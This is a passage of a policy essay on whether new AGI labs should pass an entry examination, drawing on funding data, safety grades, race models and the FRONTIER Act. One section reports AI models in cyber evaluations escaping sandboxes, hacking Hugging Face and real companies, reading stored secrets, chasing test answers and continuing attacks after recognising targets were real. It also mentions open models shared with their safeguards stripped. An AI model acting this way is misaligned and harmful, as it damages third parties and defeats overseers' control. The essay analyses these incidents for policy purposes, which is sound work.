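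The figures for SSI and Reflection come from FutureSearch. Flapping Airplanes' funding and aim come from Stanciuc (2026), *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, and its approximate headcount comes from Rojas (2026), *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff*. A fifth entrant, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in a founding round that FutureSearch calls Europe's largest ever. Its founder, David Silver, came from DeepMind. According to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, the company wants to build superintelligence with the methods DeepMind used for its game-playing AIs, and investors value it at $5 billion.

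It is hard to say whether Discovery Loop counts as an AGI project. It is run by Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist and a co-founder of Google Brain. In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) describes the company's goal as solving important problems and bringing the benefits of science to the world faster. FutureSearch is unsure whether it is an AGI company and expects it to rely mainly on other developers' models. But CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion* reports that it has already run more than 5,000 automated loops in which AI agents work to improve its own models and infrastructure. That is close to the self-improvement that worried Yudkowsky in 2008. Asking founders whether they are building AGI might therefore miss this lab, but asking what they plan to automate would probably lead to closer scrutiny.

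There is little evidence of preparation at any of the five labs. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had published a frontier safety policy by December 2025. Such a policy sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. None of the five is on the list. Discovery Loop did not yet exist and two others were only months old, but SSI and Reflection had been operating for well over a year. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* names no new lab among the accord's signatories.

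A small lab has some reason to say that these policies are for companies with dangerous models and that it has none, but it could still write one. Magic, one of METR's twelve companies, is a startup, and METR offers a template for others. The template, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, begins with cheap preliminary evaluations and keeps a separate set of measures for models at the frontier. Filling it in would cost a lab with a billion dollars almost nothing, so an examiner could fairly ask why it hadn't.

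SSI has the strongest claim to seriousness about safety, since safety is in its name and it says it intends to keep safety ahead of capabilities. Outsiders can't check whether it does, because it plans no releases before superintelligence, so there is no model to test and no system documentation to read. FutureSearch calls it the hardest of the six labs to observe. An entry test with a right to inspect would be most useful here, because ordinary disclosure laws don't apply until there is a product.

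Startup lists also leave out projects inside large companies, which need no outside investors. Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in mid-2025, and Microsoft announced a superintelligence team that November. Both companies have published safety policies and count as large under the state laws once they train at frontier scale. A regulator could easily find these teams but would need a rule on whether a new team with a new aim counts as a new entrant.

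The Chinese developers that have attracted the most scrutiny abroad include Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. None of these three has published a safety framework, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought their ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than their own initiative. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has set up an Alignment & Preparedness team and recruited researchers to study the risks of more capable systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. The team is a sign of seriousness, but it is too new to have shown whether it can overrule anyone.

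### Grades for the established developers

The best available comparison of companies' preparation is the Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026, which gave xAI the F mentioned earlier. It uses 37 indicators in six areas and evidence up to June 3, 2026. The seven reviewers graded each company in each area against absolute standards, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades. The two areas most relevant to an entry test are the quality of a company's safety framework and existential safety, which concerns the company's preparation for AI that could threaten humanity's survival.

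| Company | Overall, July 2026 | Score | Overall, December 2025 | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F | F |
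| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F | F |

Four companies' grades fell in seven months and one company's rose. The companies do best on what they put in writing and worst on the problem an entry test would address. Even what they put in writing is less reliable than it looks. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the four companies with the highest grades have weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause.

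Mistral's last place in the index is weak evidence against regulation. Mistral is French, and the EU has the most demanding rules on general-purpose models, but the index stopped collecting evidence two months before the Commission could enforce those rules. The next edition will be a fairer test of them.

The index would need a lot of work before an authority could use it as an examination. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how closely the seven reviewers agreed, and a regulator who refused a licence based on the average of seven confidential grades would have trouble defending the refusal in court. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both received a D- for safety frameworks that they haven't published, which suggests that the reviewers gave some credit for the law of the country where a company operates. The index includes no labs from the 2025 and 2026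 wave. It depends heavily on model documentation, research papers and test results, and most entrants have few of these to grade.

### Whether money and talent already work as an entry test

An opponent of a new test can argue that developers already face one when they raise money. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, which cost a great deal, and developers can get that money only by convincing experienced investors.

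This process does screen for the ability to build. Discovery Loop's 43 people include three winners of the ACM Prize in Computing, one of the field's main awards, and Dean writes that the company held more than 400 in-person interviews before it had an office. Radical Ventures counts more than 40 founders of new labs who came from DeepMind, more than from the other three frontier labs combined. The creationist whom Yudkowsky met at lunch would probably have struggled to raise a billion dollars in this market, though more because he wasn't famous than because of his views on evolution.

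Whether investors also check for safety is harder to establish, because they don't publish their questions. The Radical Ventures essay gives some indication. It lists five key risks of investing in these labs:

- Cheap imitations and open-weight models could make a lab's abilities commonplace before it has a business.
- The lab might be unable to pay for its next round of computing power without giving away too much of the company.
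- The established labs could overtake it.
- There may be few companies left that want to buy it.
- Its revenue might never justify the price that investors paid.

All five are commercial, and none covers accidents, theft of the model or loss of control. This is one firm's essay, partly an advertisement to founders, and the firm may ask tougher questions in private. But the firm is important because it co-led Discovery Loop's funding round.

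Investors have similar incentives. They have a reason to avoid an accident that would ruin the company, but they can lose only the money they put in, however much the accident harms others. Radical Ventures also explains that most new labs will not reach the frontier and that a single success may pay for the whole portfolio. An investor who thinks like this wants to back many long shots, most of which a safety examiner would want to turn away. The essay's pessimistic scenario is a wind-down or fire sale in which the staff leave and the intellectual property is stranded. An investor would write off the loss, but an examiner would want to know who ends up with the model.

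Some investors presumably care about safety. SSI raised its first billion within four months on a promise of safety, and Discovery Loop's backers include Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has warned for years that people may lose control of AI. Neither case shows that anyone inspected a safety plan before investing. Radical Ventures explains SSI's success by saying that investors were investing in its people and goal rather than in anything the lab had demonstrated.

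Suppliers of computing power may be more effective gatekeepers than investors. Radical Ventures says that new labs are now limited by whether they can secure access to chips for several years, and no longer by money. Nvidia invested $5 billion in SSI in July 2026, in a deal that also gave SSI priority access to Nvidia's next generation of chips. Reflection rents its computing power from SpaceX for $150 million a month under a lease that either side can end on 90 days' notice. SpaceX can therefore shut down most of Reflection's training for any reason, a power that no American AI regulator has over any lab.

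Nothing obliges these suppliers to use that power for safety. Nvidia signed the White House accord, but its commitments cover how a company develops its own technology, not whom it sells to. The suppliers also have their own interests. Nvidia profits from every additional lab, and Alphabet, Google's parent, has invested in Discovery Loop while competing at the frontier. Still, a government that wanted to add a safety question to the existing barrier could instruct a few suppliers more easily than hundreds of investors.

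### How quickly the barrier falls

The cost of entry protects anyone only while it stays high. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that AI training becomes about six times as efficient each year, meaning that developers can get the same result from a sixth of the operations. If a result takes C operations today, then after t years it takes

C ÷ 6^t.

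The requirement halves roughly every four and a half months. For a result that needs 10^26 operations today, the sample lab's 10,000 chips would have to run for this long, with the cost based on an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour:

| When | Operations needed | Time on 10,000 chips | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 | 116 days | $56 million |
| After one year | 1.7×10^25 | 19 days | $9 million |
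| After two years | 2.8×10^24 | 3 days | $1.5 million |
| After three years | 4.6×10^23 | 13 hours | $260,000 |

These sums cover one successful run and leave out salaries, data and failed experiments, which is why a lab such as Reflection pays nearly three times the top figure in rent every month. The sixfold rate is also an average that may not continue, and a newcomer benefits only from improvements it knows about, some of which are trade secrets. But researchers publish, change employers and found companies, so the secrets tend to spread. Flapping Airplanes was founded to find more such improvements, and if it succeeds, the barrier will fall faster for everyone who learns them.

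Meanwhile, staying at the frontier gets more expensive, because the leaders have the same improvements or better ones and keep adding chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $5.3 billion in the seven years between OpenAI's founding and the launch of ChatGPT. SSI alone now has more than that, but it is still a minor player because the frontier labs' combined funding has reached nearly $400 billion.

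FutureSearch forecasts that SSI will have a frontier model in April 2031, Reflection in October 2031, Ineffable in 2036 and Discovery Loop in 2038. These dates are very uncertain. SSI's range runs from November 2027 to July 2039, and the ranges for the other three include the possibility that they never have one. FutureSearch's standard is also relative. A lab that releases its models has to place one among the top five on a recognised index, so it could fall short every year while building systems more capable than any that exist today.

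A rough calculation shows how both trends can hold at once. FutureSearch expects SSI to have 0.29 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2028, while OpenAI is building towards 10 gigawatts, about 34 times as much. At a sixfold improvement each year, efficiency rises 36-fold in two years. If SSI learned of every improvement and used the same share of its chips for training as OpenAI, it could match any OpenAI result about two years later, though it would never catch up.

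How reassuring this is depends on where the danger lies. If the main danger comes from the first AGI, most newcomers already lack the money to compete, and a test should concentrate on the few companies that might build it first. None of those companies scores above a D+ on existential safety. If any badly controlled AGI could do great harm, the cost of chips only delays newcomers by a couple of years, after which anyone can enter.

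A newcomer who starts from an open-weight model does not have to wait even that long. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, that in September 2026 the best open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Leading labs also hold back some of their models, as Anthropic did with Mythos, so the gap to the best existing models may be wider. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and the new American labs are not the reason the gap has narrowed. Reflection's first open-weight model, released in October, scored 30 on an index where the fifth-placed model scored 54.

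Whoever downloads such a model gets its abilities without the security staff, monitoring or incident procedures of the company that trained it. The model's safeguards are also easy to remove, and people already share versions that no longer refuse dangerous requests. The state laws probably don't cover someone who improves a downloaded model with 10^24 operations. That would take less than 12 days on 1,000 rented chips and cost about $560,000 at $2 per chip per hour, which a founder could raise without venture capital.

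## Judging whether rival projects make regulation pressing

The usual case for acting soon rests on the number of projects more than on the faults of any one of them. It has four premises:

1. Many organisations can start an AGI project.
2. Some of them will be careless.
3. One organisation's failure could harm everyone.
4. Rivals push even careful organisations to cut safety.

If all of this is true, delaying regulation is dangerous, because every new project brings its own risk and also makes the existing projects riskier. However, the premises support different rules. The carelessness of newcomers is a reason to check them, but if competition makes good labs careless, an exam that every leading lab passes won't help. The remedy in that case is fewer competitors or an agreement between them.

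### How many teams would bother to compete

As training gets cheaper, more people can afford to start. Whether they would want to is another matter, since a team that is bound to lose only wastes its money. Economists model research races of this kind as all-pay contests, in which every team pays its own costs and only the winner gets a prize. With two teams and a prize worth 1, a team's chance of winning is

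a × x ÷ (b + x + y),

where x is its own investment, y is its rival's, a is the best chance its technology could ever give it, and b measures how hard the research is. Each unit of investment costs c. Suppose each team wants the highest chance of winning it can get without expecting to lose money. Then the outcome depends on one figure per team, a ÷ c − b. The team with the higher figure invests exactly that amount, and the other stays out.

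For example, suppose b is 2 and c is 0.1 for both teams, while a is 0.8 for the stronger team and 0.6 for the weaker one. Their figures are 6 and 4. The stronger team invests 6 and wins with probability 0.8 × 6 ÷ 8, or 60%. The weaker team would now get back at most 0.075 for every 0.1 it spent, so it doesn't enter. With any number of teams, only those tied for the highest figure compete. If AGI is hard to build, the cost of competing keeps the number of competitors small even without regulation.

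Investors have nevertheless funded dozens of new labs. Two changes to the model help explain this. First, the stronger team may care more about profit than about winning. With the numbers above, it would then invest only 2 if it were alone, which leaves room for its rival to compete. When both teams compete, the stronger invests 1.5 and the weaker 2.5, and the weaker team becomes more likely to win, at 25% against 20%. A startup whose founders want AGI above all else could therefore beat a better-equipped corporation that is more concerned with profit.

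The other change is that a lab may still have a model to sell, or staff whom a larger company wants to hire, even if it fails to build AGI. Either possibility makes it more attractive to start a project that is unlikely to succeed.

So the first premise is true of starting a project, but much less clearly true of finishing first. The contest model fits finishing first better, because a few companies have most of the money and the forecasts for the new labs run into the 2030s. How much this difference matters depends on whether a project can do harm without finishing first.

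### What each careless project adds

Well-meaning, intelligent people can start a harmful project. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, and each of whom can take a step that affects everyone. Each member estimates the value of the step with some error. If the step is harmful, it still goes ahead when one member overestimates its value badly enough, so the most optimistic member decides for the whole group. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the 1850s, and the landowner who did, Thomas Austin, reportedly thought that a few could do little harm.

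Yudkowsky's point about optimistic founders is an informal version of the same idea. The formal one goes as follows. Let V be the true value of the step, which is negative, and let F be the cumulative distribution of people's errors. Each person wrongly approves with probability

p = 1 − F(−V),

and the chance that at least one of N people does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, each person has a 16% chance of wrongly judging V to be positive. The chance that at least one person acts is 29% with two people and about half with four. This happens even though nobody is biased, because errors are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic but only optimistic errors can lead someone to act.

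A sufficiently rational person could correct for this alone, by asking what the step is probably worth given that everyone else has declined to take it. Careful bidders at auctions make a similar correction, because the winner is usually the person who overestimated the item most. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, each member of a group of four should act only if their own estimate of the step's value is at least one standard deviation above zero. They doubted that people can do such calculations in practice, and suggested following existing laws or holding a vote. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the group's bias towards action. A licensing authority would likewise stop the most optimistic founder from deciding for everyone, but its own mistakes would also affect everyone.

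The curse is also hard to apply to entry because it concerns steps that nobody has taken yet, and several capable companies are already trying to build AGI. Refusing entry to the next optimist won't undo that. The curse applies more directly to steps that remain, such as publishing the weights of a model that every other lab considers too dangerous to publish, which a single lab could do alone.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the theory, relies on Bostrom and colleagues' concession that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. Galileo's contemporaries, for example, would have outvoted him. Bostrom and colleagues answered that people may be more likely to remember mavericks who succeeded than those who did damage, and that past societies may have been so deferential that they benefited from a bias towards action. Neither answer settles the matter, and an authority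 with a veto over research would surely have blocked some valuable work. But history includes only gambles that humanity survived, so it is weak evidence about one that could cause human extinction.

The same formula gives the combined risk from rival projects. Suppose each project has a 2% chance of causing a disaster. Five independent projects then carry a combined risk of 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%. For 72 projects, the number the 2020 survey found, the risk is about 77%. The 2% is only for illustration, since nobody has measured the real figure, and the result also depends heavily on the assumption that the projects' risks are independent. The table shows how the combined risk changes if part of each project's 2% comes from a flaw that all the projects share, such as a training method that looks safe but isn't.

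| Source of each project's 2% risk | 5 projects | 72 projects |
|---|---|---|
| All of it separate | 10% | 77% |
| Half separate, half from a shared flaw | 6% | 52% |
| All of it from a shared flaw | 2% | 2% |

AI developers hire from the same pool, read the same papers and train their models in similar ways, so some of the risk must be shared. This makes the 77% an overestimate if everything else stays the same. It also weakens the case for screening. In the bottom row, an examiner could turn away 71 of the 72 projects without changing the risk.

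The assumption that all projects are equally capable is even worse, because most of the 72 had no realistic prospect of building anything dangerous. If the four large projects each had a 2% risk and the other 68 each had a 0.01% risk, the total risk would be 8.4%, and closing all 68 would reduce it only to 7.8%. A test that concentrated on the small projects would therefore do little to reduce the total risk.

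A careless project adds much more to the total risk when it is also capable. If five projects each carry a 2% risk, adding a sixth with a 20% risk raises the total from 10% to 28%, so an examiner who kept the sixth project out would remove nearly two thirds of the danger. This is the situation in which an entry test is worthwhile, provided the examiner can tell a 20% project from a 2% project before either has built anything. Projects this dangerous also have to be rare, because keeping a newcomer out achieves little if the established labs are just as dangerous.

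### When the best-qualified labs fail

Events in the summer of 2026 gave some reason to think that rival projects might make regulation pressing. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could exploit software flaws, and had reduced their usual refusals for the test. The models were not supposed to have general internet access, but they found a previously unknown flaw in software that the test environment relied on and got online. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to get them.

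According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarised OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. About a month earlier, an internal OpenAI team had seen agents going online when they weren't allowed to. The agents eventually ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They also got into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring. OpenAI found evidence that its training may have encouraged some of this by sometimes rewarding models that got results by unintended routes.

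Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, starting in April (the company's count later rose to four cases). Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left the connection open. The models mistook real companies for parts of the exercise. One model kept attacking after it recognised that its target was real, another noticed the signs but convinced itself otherwise, and the newest stopped when it realised the target was real. Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

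Anthropic and OpenAI have the two highest overall grades in the Future of Life Institute's index. They employ many of the field's safety researchers and publish more about their precautions than most of their competitors. If these two failed an entry test, everyone else would too, so no usable test would have prevented the breaches. Examiners also could not have detected the problems at the time of entry. Someone examining OpenAI in 2015, for example, could not have foreseen how an on-call team would handle an alert eleven years later. Rules about containment, monitoring and incident reports for labs already in operation look more likely to prevent a repetition than a check on founders.

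Legislators drew much the same conclusion. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of the House introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The main federal bills that WLRN described in September in *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* cover audits, shutdowns, the control of agents and an outright ban on superintelligence, but none would require newcomers to pass an examination.

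Supporters of a test reply, with some evidence, that a careless entrant could do worse. Matt Suiche, an engineer at the security company Tolmo, told reporters that breaches like OpenAI's were possible with technology available well outside the frontier labs, and that his company's agents had produced similar results without the latest models (Geo News, *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach*, 2026). If he is right, a small lab working on a downloaded model could cause a similar accident today.

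It might also never find out. Anthropic discovered its incidents because it had kept the transcripts and went looking, and the two breached organisations it reached had noticed nothing. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade Research, a group that studies the offensive abilities of AI systems, told reporters he suspected that other top companies had missed incidents or kept them quiet, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 companies during tests*. Known failures will tend to come from labs that search for failures and publish them, so counting them is a poor way to compare careful labs with careless ones. A regulator that punished disclosure would make the count even less informative.

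How a lab responds to an accident also matters. Anthropic suspended all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. OpenAI shut down and encrypted the research model involved, brought in outside investigators and delayed the release of its next model. The sample lab, with 40 staff and no revenue, may have nobody on call at night, and a long suspension would use up money it can't replace.

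This reply is reasonable, but it concerns what careless entrants could do, not what leading labs did in the breaches. A weaker developer also proved useful when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack. The leading American models refused to process the data because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), which has a D- in the safety index. A strict entry test would probably have kept Z.ai out, and Hugging Face would have lost a tool it needed within hours.

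The breaches show that a developer's mistake can affect people who never dealt with that developer, but they do not show that one failure could harm everyone. In one of Anthropic's cases, a model put a malicious software package on a public index that it mistook for a simulated one, and 15 real systems ran the package within about an hour. Economists would recognise this externality as a normal reason for regulation, though it is far from a catastrophe.

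Opinions differ sharply about how close AI is to being dangerous. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents capable of taking over the internet. Trump called such fears a hoax, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia has called the risks overblown, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Someone who agrees with Trump and Huang about catastrophe could still support rules on containing tests, but would have little reason to want an examination before a company may start developing AGI.

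### How competition can lower safety

The last premise is the one that doesn't depend on anybody being careless to begin with. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between teams that all understand the danger and all want to avoid it. The model has five ingredients:

- Capability is a team's ability to build AI. It is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ.
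- Safety is the level of precaution that a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.
- The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- Enmity, e, is how much a team minds losing. It values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
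- Information has three settings. Teams may know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best, given what the others are doing. When μ is large, skill decides the race, because giving up all precautions improves a team's score by only 1.

Two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1 both choose a safety level of 0.5 if neither knows its own capability or the other's. If one team cut its level to 0.49, its chance of winning would rise from 50% to 51%. Because a win is worth 0.5 and a loss nothing, this would raise its expected payoff by 0.005. But a disaster would also become one percentage point more likely in the half of races it would have won anyway, which would lower its expected payoff by 0.005. These effects cancel out, so neither team has a reason to change its level. If their capabilities turn out to be 0.8 and 0.5, the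 stronger team wins, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

If each team knows only its own capability, the best choice is a safety level of half that capability, or 0.4 for the stronger team and 0.25 for the weaker. The stronger team wins again, now with a 60% chance of disaster. If each team also knows its rival's capability, the stronger team knows that the weaker one could abandon every precaution and score 0.5. To match that score, the stronger team can choose a safety level of at most 0.3, which raises the chance of disaster to 70%.

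Those figures are for one pair of capabilities. Averaged over all the capabilities that the teams might have, still with an enmity of 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, three teams | μ = 10, two teams | μ = 10, three teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 75% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
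| Everyone's | 67% | 75% | 9.7% | 14.0% |

When cutting corners on safety can decide the race, adding a third team increases the risk, whatever the teams know about capabilities. When skill matters most, a third team still increases the risk if every team's capability is public. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a third team makes no difference until the number of teams multiplied by their enmity exceeds μ.

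The exception is the middle row at a μ of 10, where the third team halves the risk. Only weak teams cut corners there, because strong ones expect to win anyway. With two teams, a team cuts corners only if its capability is below 2, so a reckless winner requires both to be that weak, which happens 4% of the time. With three teams the cutoff rises to 3, but all three must fall below it, and the chance of that is 2.7%. At full enmity, a third team lowers the risk whenever μ is above about 5. But with a μ of 10, the risk is lowest at four teams, about 0.5%, and climbs back to 9% by ten teams.

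In this model, an entry test can exclude the weakest team without reducing the risk. Suppose everyone knows that the teams' capabilities are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. The leader's safety depends only on its lead over the second team, so it is 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%. Turning away the weakest team would not change that. If the two strongest teams merged and kept a capability of 0.8, the lead would grow to 0.6 and the chance of disaster would fall to 40%. Armstrong and colleagues recommended encouraging mergers for roughly this reason. A competition authority would probably object to a merger of the two leading AI companies, since its job is to prevent mergers of that kind.

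The model also implies that an examiner should be careful about publishing scores. Each lab can learn from rankings how close its rivals are, and in most of the cases above that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. But according to the paper, secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to build trust and reach an agreement.

All of this assumes that safety measures slow development. Mark Beall, head of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, disputes that. In supporting the shutdown bill, he argued that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", meaning that developers who can control their agents will ship sooner and win more customers. He may be right over several years, but in 2026 the trade-off was clear. OpenAI said in July that its new controls had slowed its research, and Amodei said in November that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to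 improve security and alignment, as Common Dreams reported.

But these delays also count against the premise, because both companies slowed down with rivals close behind them. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, made the point more bluntly when he told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to be responsible. Amodei answers that voluntary action by a single company is not enough. The delays followed public embarrassment and lasted weeks or months, a small sacrifice compared with giving up the lead. When there was no scandal, the four companies with the highest safety grades weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. Competitive pressure is therefore probably real, although a bad enough scandal can outweigh it for a while.

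A second assumption of the race model, that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, is harder to defend. It implies that a reckless team that finishes last is harmless. In the 2% arithmetic, by contrast, every project is dangerous wherever it finishes. The breaches of 2026 support the arithmetic on this point, since the models were still in testing and no team had won the race. If losing teams can do damage too, turning away a weak but reckless project is worth more than the race model implies.

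### Whether rules at home give the lead to foreign rivals

Opponents of regulation also cite the race, but as a reason not to regulate. They argue that if the other team is in China, rules in the United States slow only the American one. Trump has said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Sacks has warned that overregulation could lose the United States its lead of six to nine months over China, according to Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. Gulf News reported in *Trump administration reluctant to slow AI, Democrats see urgent need* that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said losing would threaten every American. It also reported that Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, accepted that rogue AI was a risk but considered it a far bigger risk that a malevolent actor might have a better AI than the one protecting Americans.

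The race model shows when they would be right. In the earlier example, the teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and each knows the other's strength and would regard the other's success as a disaster. Suppose the stronger team is American and the weaker one Chinese. With no regulation, the American team wins with a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If American law requires a safety level of 0.5, the American team's score drops to 0.3. The Chinese team can then win with a safety level just under 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster to about 80%.

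A stricter law is better for the world but no better for the United States. If the law requires complete safety, the American team falls so far behind that the Chinese team can win with a safety level just under 0.7, which lowers the chance of disaster to about 30%. On these numbers, any requirement between 0.3 and 0.6 is worse than no rule. A requirement below 0.3 has no effect, because the American team would meet it anyway.

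A country that is well ahead can give up some of its lead for safety. If the Chinese team's capability were 0.2, the American team could maintain a safety level of 0.6 without falling behind, so a law requiring 0.5 would put it at no disadvantage. The American lead of six to nine months is moderate, and a 90-day delay to the leading labs' work would use up between a third and a half of it if Chinese developers kept going.

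An entry test needn't do that. It applies to organisations that have not begun, almost all of which are behind the frontier. Delaying the sample lab by three months would not change the American lead. The argument from foreign rivals is therefore much stronger against limits on the leading labs than against a check on newcomers, though politicians tend to use it against both. It still has some force against an entry test, because founders might move to a country that doesn't examine them. A newcomer might also have the idea that the country needs, which is roughly what the investors in Flapping Airplanes are betting on.

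The test might even protect the lead. A lab can lose its advantage if its model is stolen, and a foreign government that steals a model avoids the cost of training it. A startup with billion-dollar computing power and amateur security would be an easy target. If Hassett is worried about which AI a malevolent actor has access to, he has a reason to ask new labs about their security before they train anything valuable.

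Amodei accepts the premise about foreign rivals but still wants a slowdown. He wrote in November that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he opposes a general pause partly for that reason. He proposes that democratic governments adopt common standards and negotiate with authoritarian powers such as China. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had asked for something similar in July. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic's models gained unauthorised 'real-world' access during testing*, their petition called on the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. Amodei signed it. Sam Altman of OpenAI did not, but said the industry might have to slow down to give society time to prepare.

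The theory of the unilateralist's curse supports advocates of regulation on the need for agreement, and their opponents on the limits of national law. Bostrom and colleagues pointed out that when each country makes its own rules, the choice moves from individuals to countries, and the country with the most favourable view of an activity is the most likely to allow it. An American entry test would stop the most optimistic American founder but not the most optimistic government, and Trump has made clear that he doesn't want his own government to be slower than any other.

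His way of describing the race may also make it more dangerous. In the two-team example with a μ of 1 and no information, an enmity of 1 gives a 50% chance of disaster. The chance falls to zero at an enmity of 0.5, because teams that can tolerate a rival's success have no reason to gamble to prevent it. Governments can lower enmity to some extent through joint projects and shared discoveries. But if a hostile state with AGI would be as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 1 is accurate, and diplomacy could change how the sides race only by first changing what each would do if it won.

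## Deciding which projects a test should cover

A coverage threshold is the amount of compute, spending, revenue or capability above which a rule applies. Setting one is harder for an entry test than for most rules, because the examiner has to find a project before it has done anything. A test is most useful when it stops a careless newcomer with substantial resources. A good threshold would therefore cover the sample lab before any training starts and exempt a university group on a small grant.

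The trigger for the test will sometimes misclassify projects. Examining a harmless lab takes some of its time and money, but missing a dangerous one lets it train without being examined. The more dangerous people expect AGI to be, the more needless examinations they will accept to avoid one miss, and no choice of trigger settles their disagreement about the danger.

### What founders say and what investors believe

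The most direct trigger is a declared aim of building AGI. An official can read it on a lab's website long before training begins, but a founder can delete it just as easily. Once a bill passed, lawyers would advise every lab to drop the word, and the test would apply to the labs that stayed candid. Even if nobody tried to avoid the test, this trigger would select the wrong projects. Judging by the 2020 survey, it would have covered the developer of a checkers program but not Google Brain.

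A developer's intentions work better as a trigger for the test when they concern something measurable. California's law covers a developer that intends to use more than 10^26 computing operations, and a lab that has reserved 10,000 chips for eight months can't easily deny such a plan. An intention to build AGI is much easier to dispute, partly because people disagree about what AGI is.

A company can also have a valuation before it trains a model. Unlike revenue, a valuation reflects what the company might build, and investors value Ineffable Intelligence at $5 billion on that basis. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a commentary from the Canary Institute, repeats a valuation of $32 billion for Safe Superintelligence (SSI), whose website had about 320 words. Outsiders could measure little else about the company at that stage.

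The amount of money a lab has raised seems a better trigger for the test than its valuation, since it is harder to disguise and pays for the chips. Valuations rise and fall with interest rates and fashion, and a private company gets a new one only when it sells shares. A founder who wanted to stay under a threshold could borrow instead, or sell notes that convert into shares at a later price. University and government projects have no valuation. A valuation trigger would also catch payment companies and drug developers with no interest in AGI, so it would need a second condition.

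### Revenue and spending in the FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill that combines compute, revenue and spending. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and each higher tier keeps the duties of the tiers below it:

| Tier | Training compute | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
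|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Above 10^26 operations | Any | Any | Publish a transparency report on release; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Above 10^26 operations | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework, hire an auditor every year, register |
| Very large | Above 10^26 operations | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain a government-licensed verifier, an outside body that assesses safety measures |

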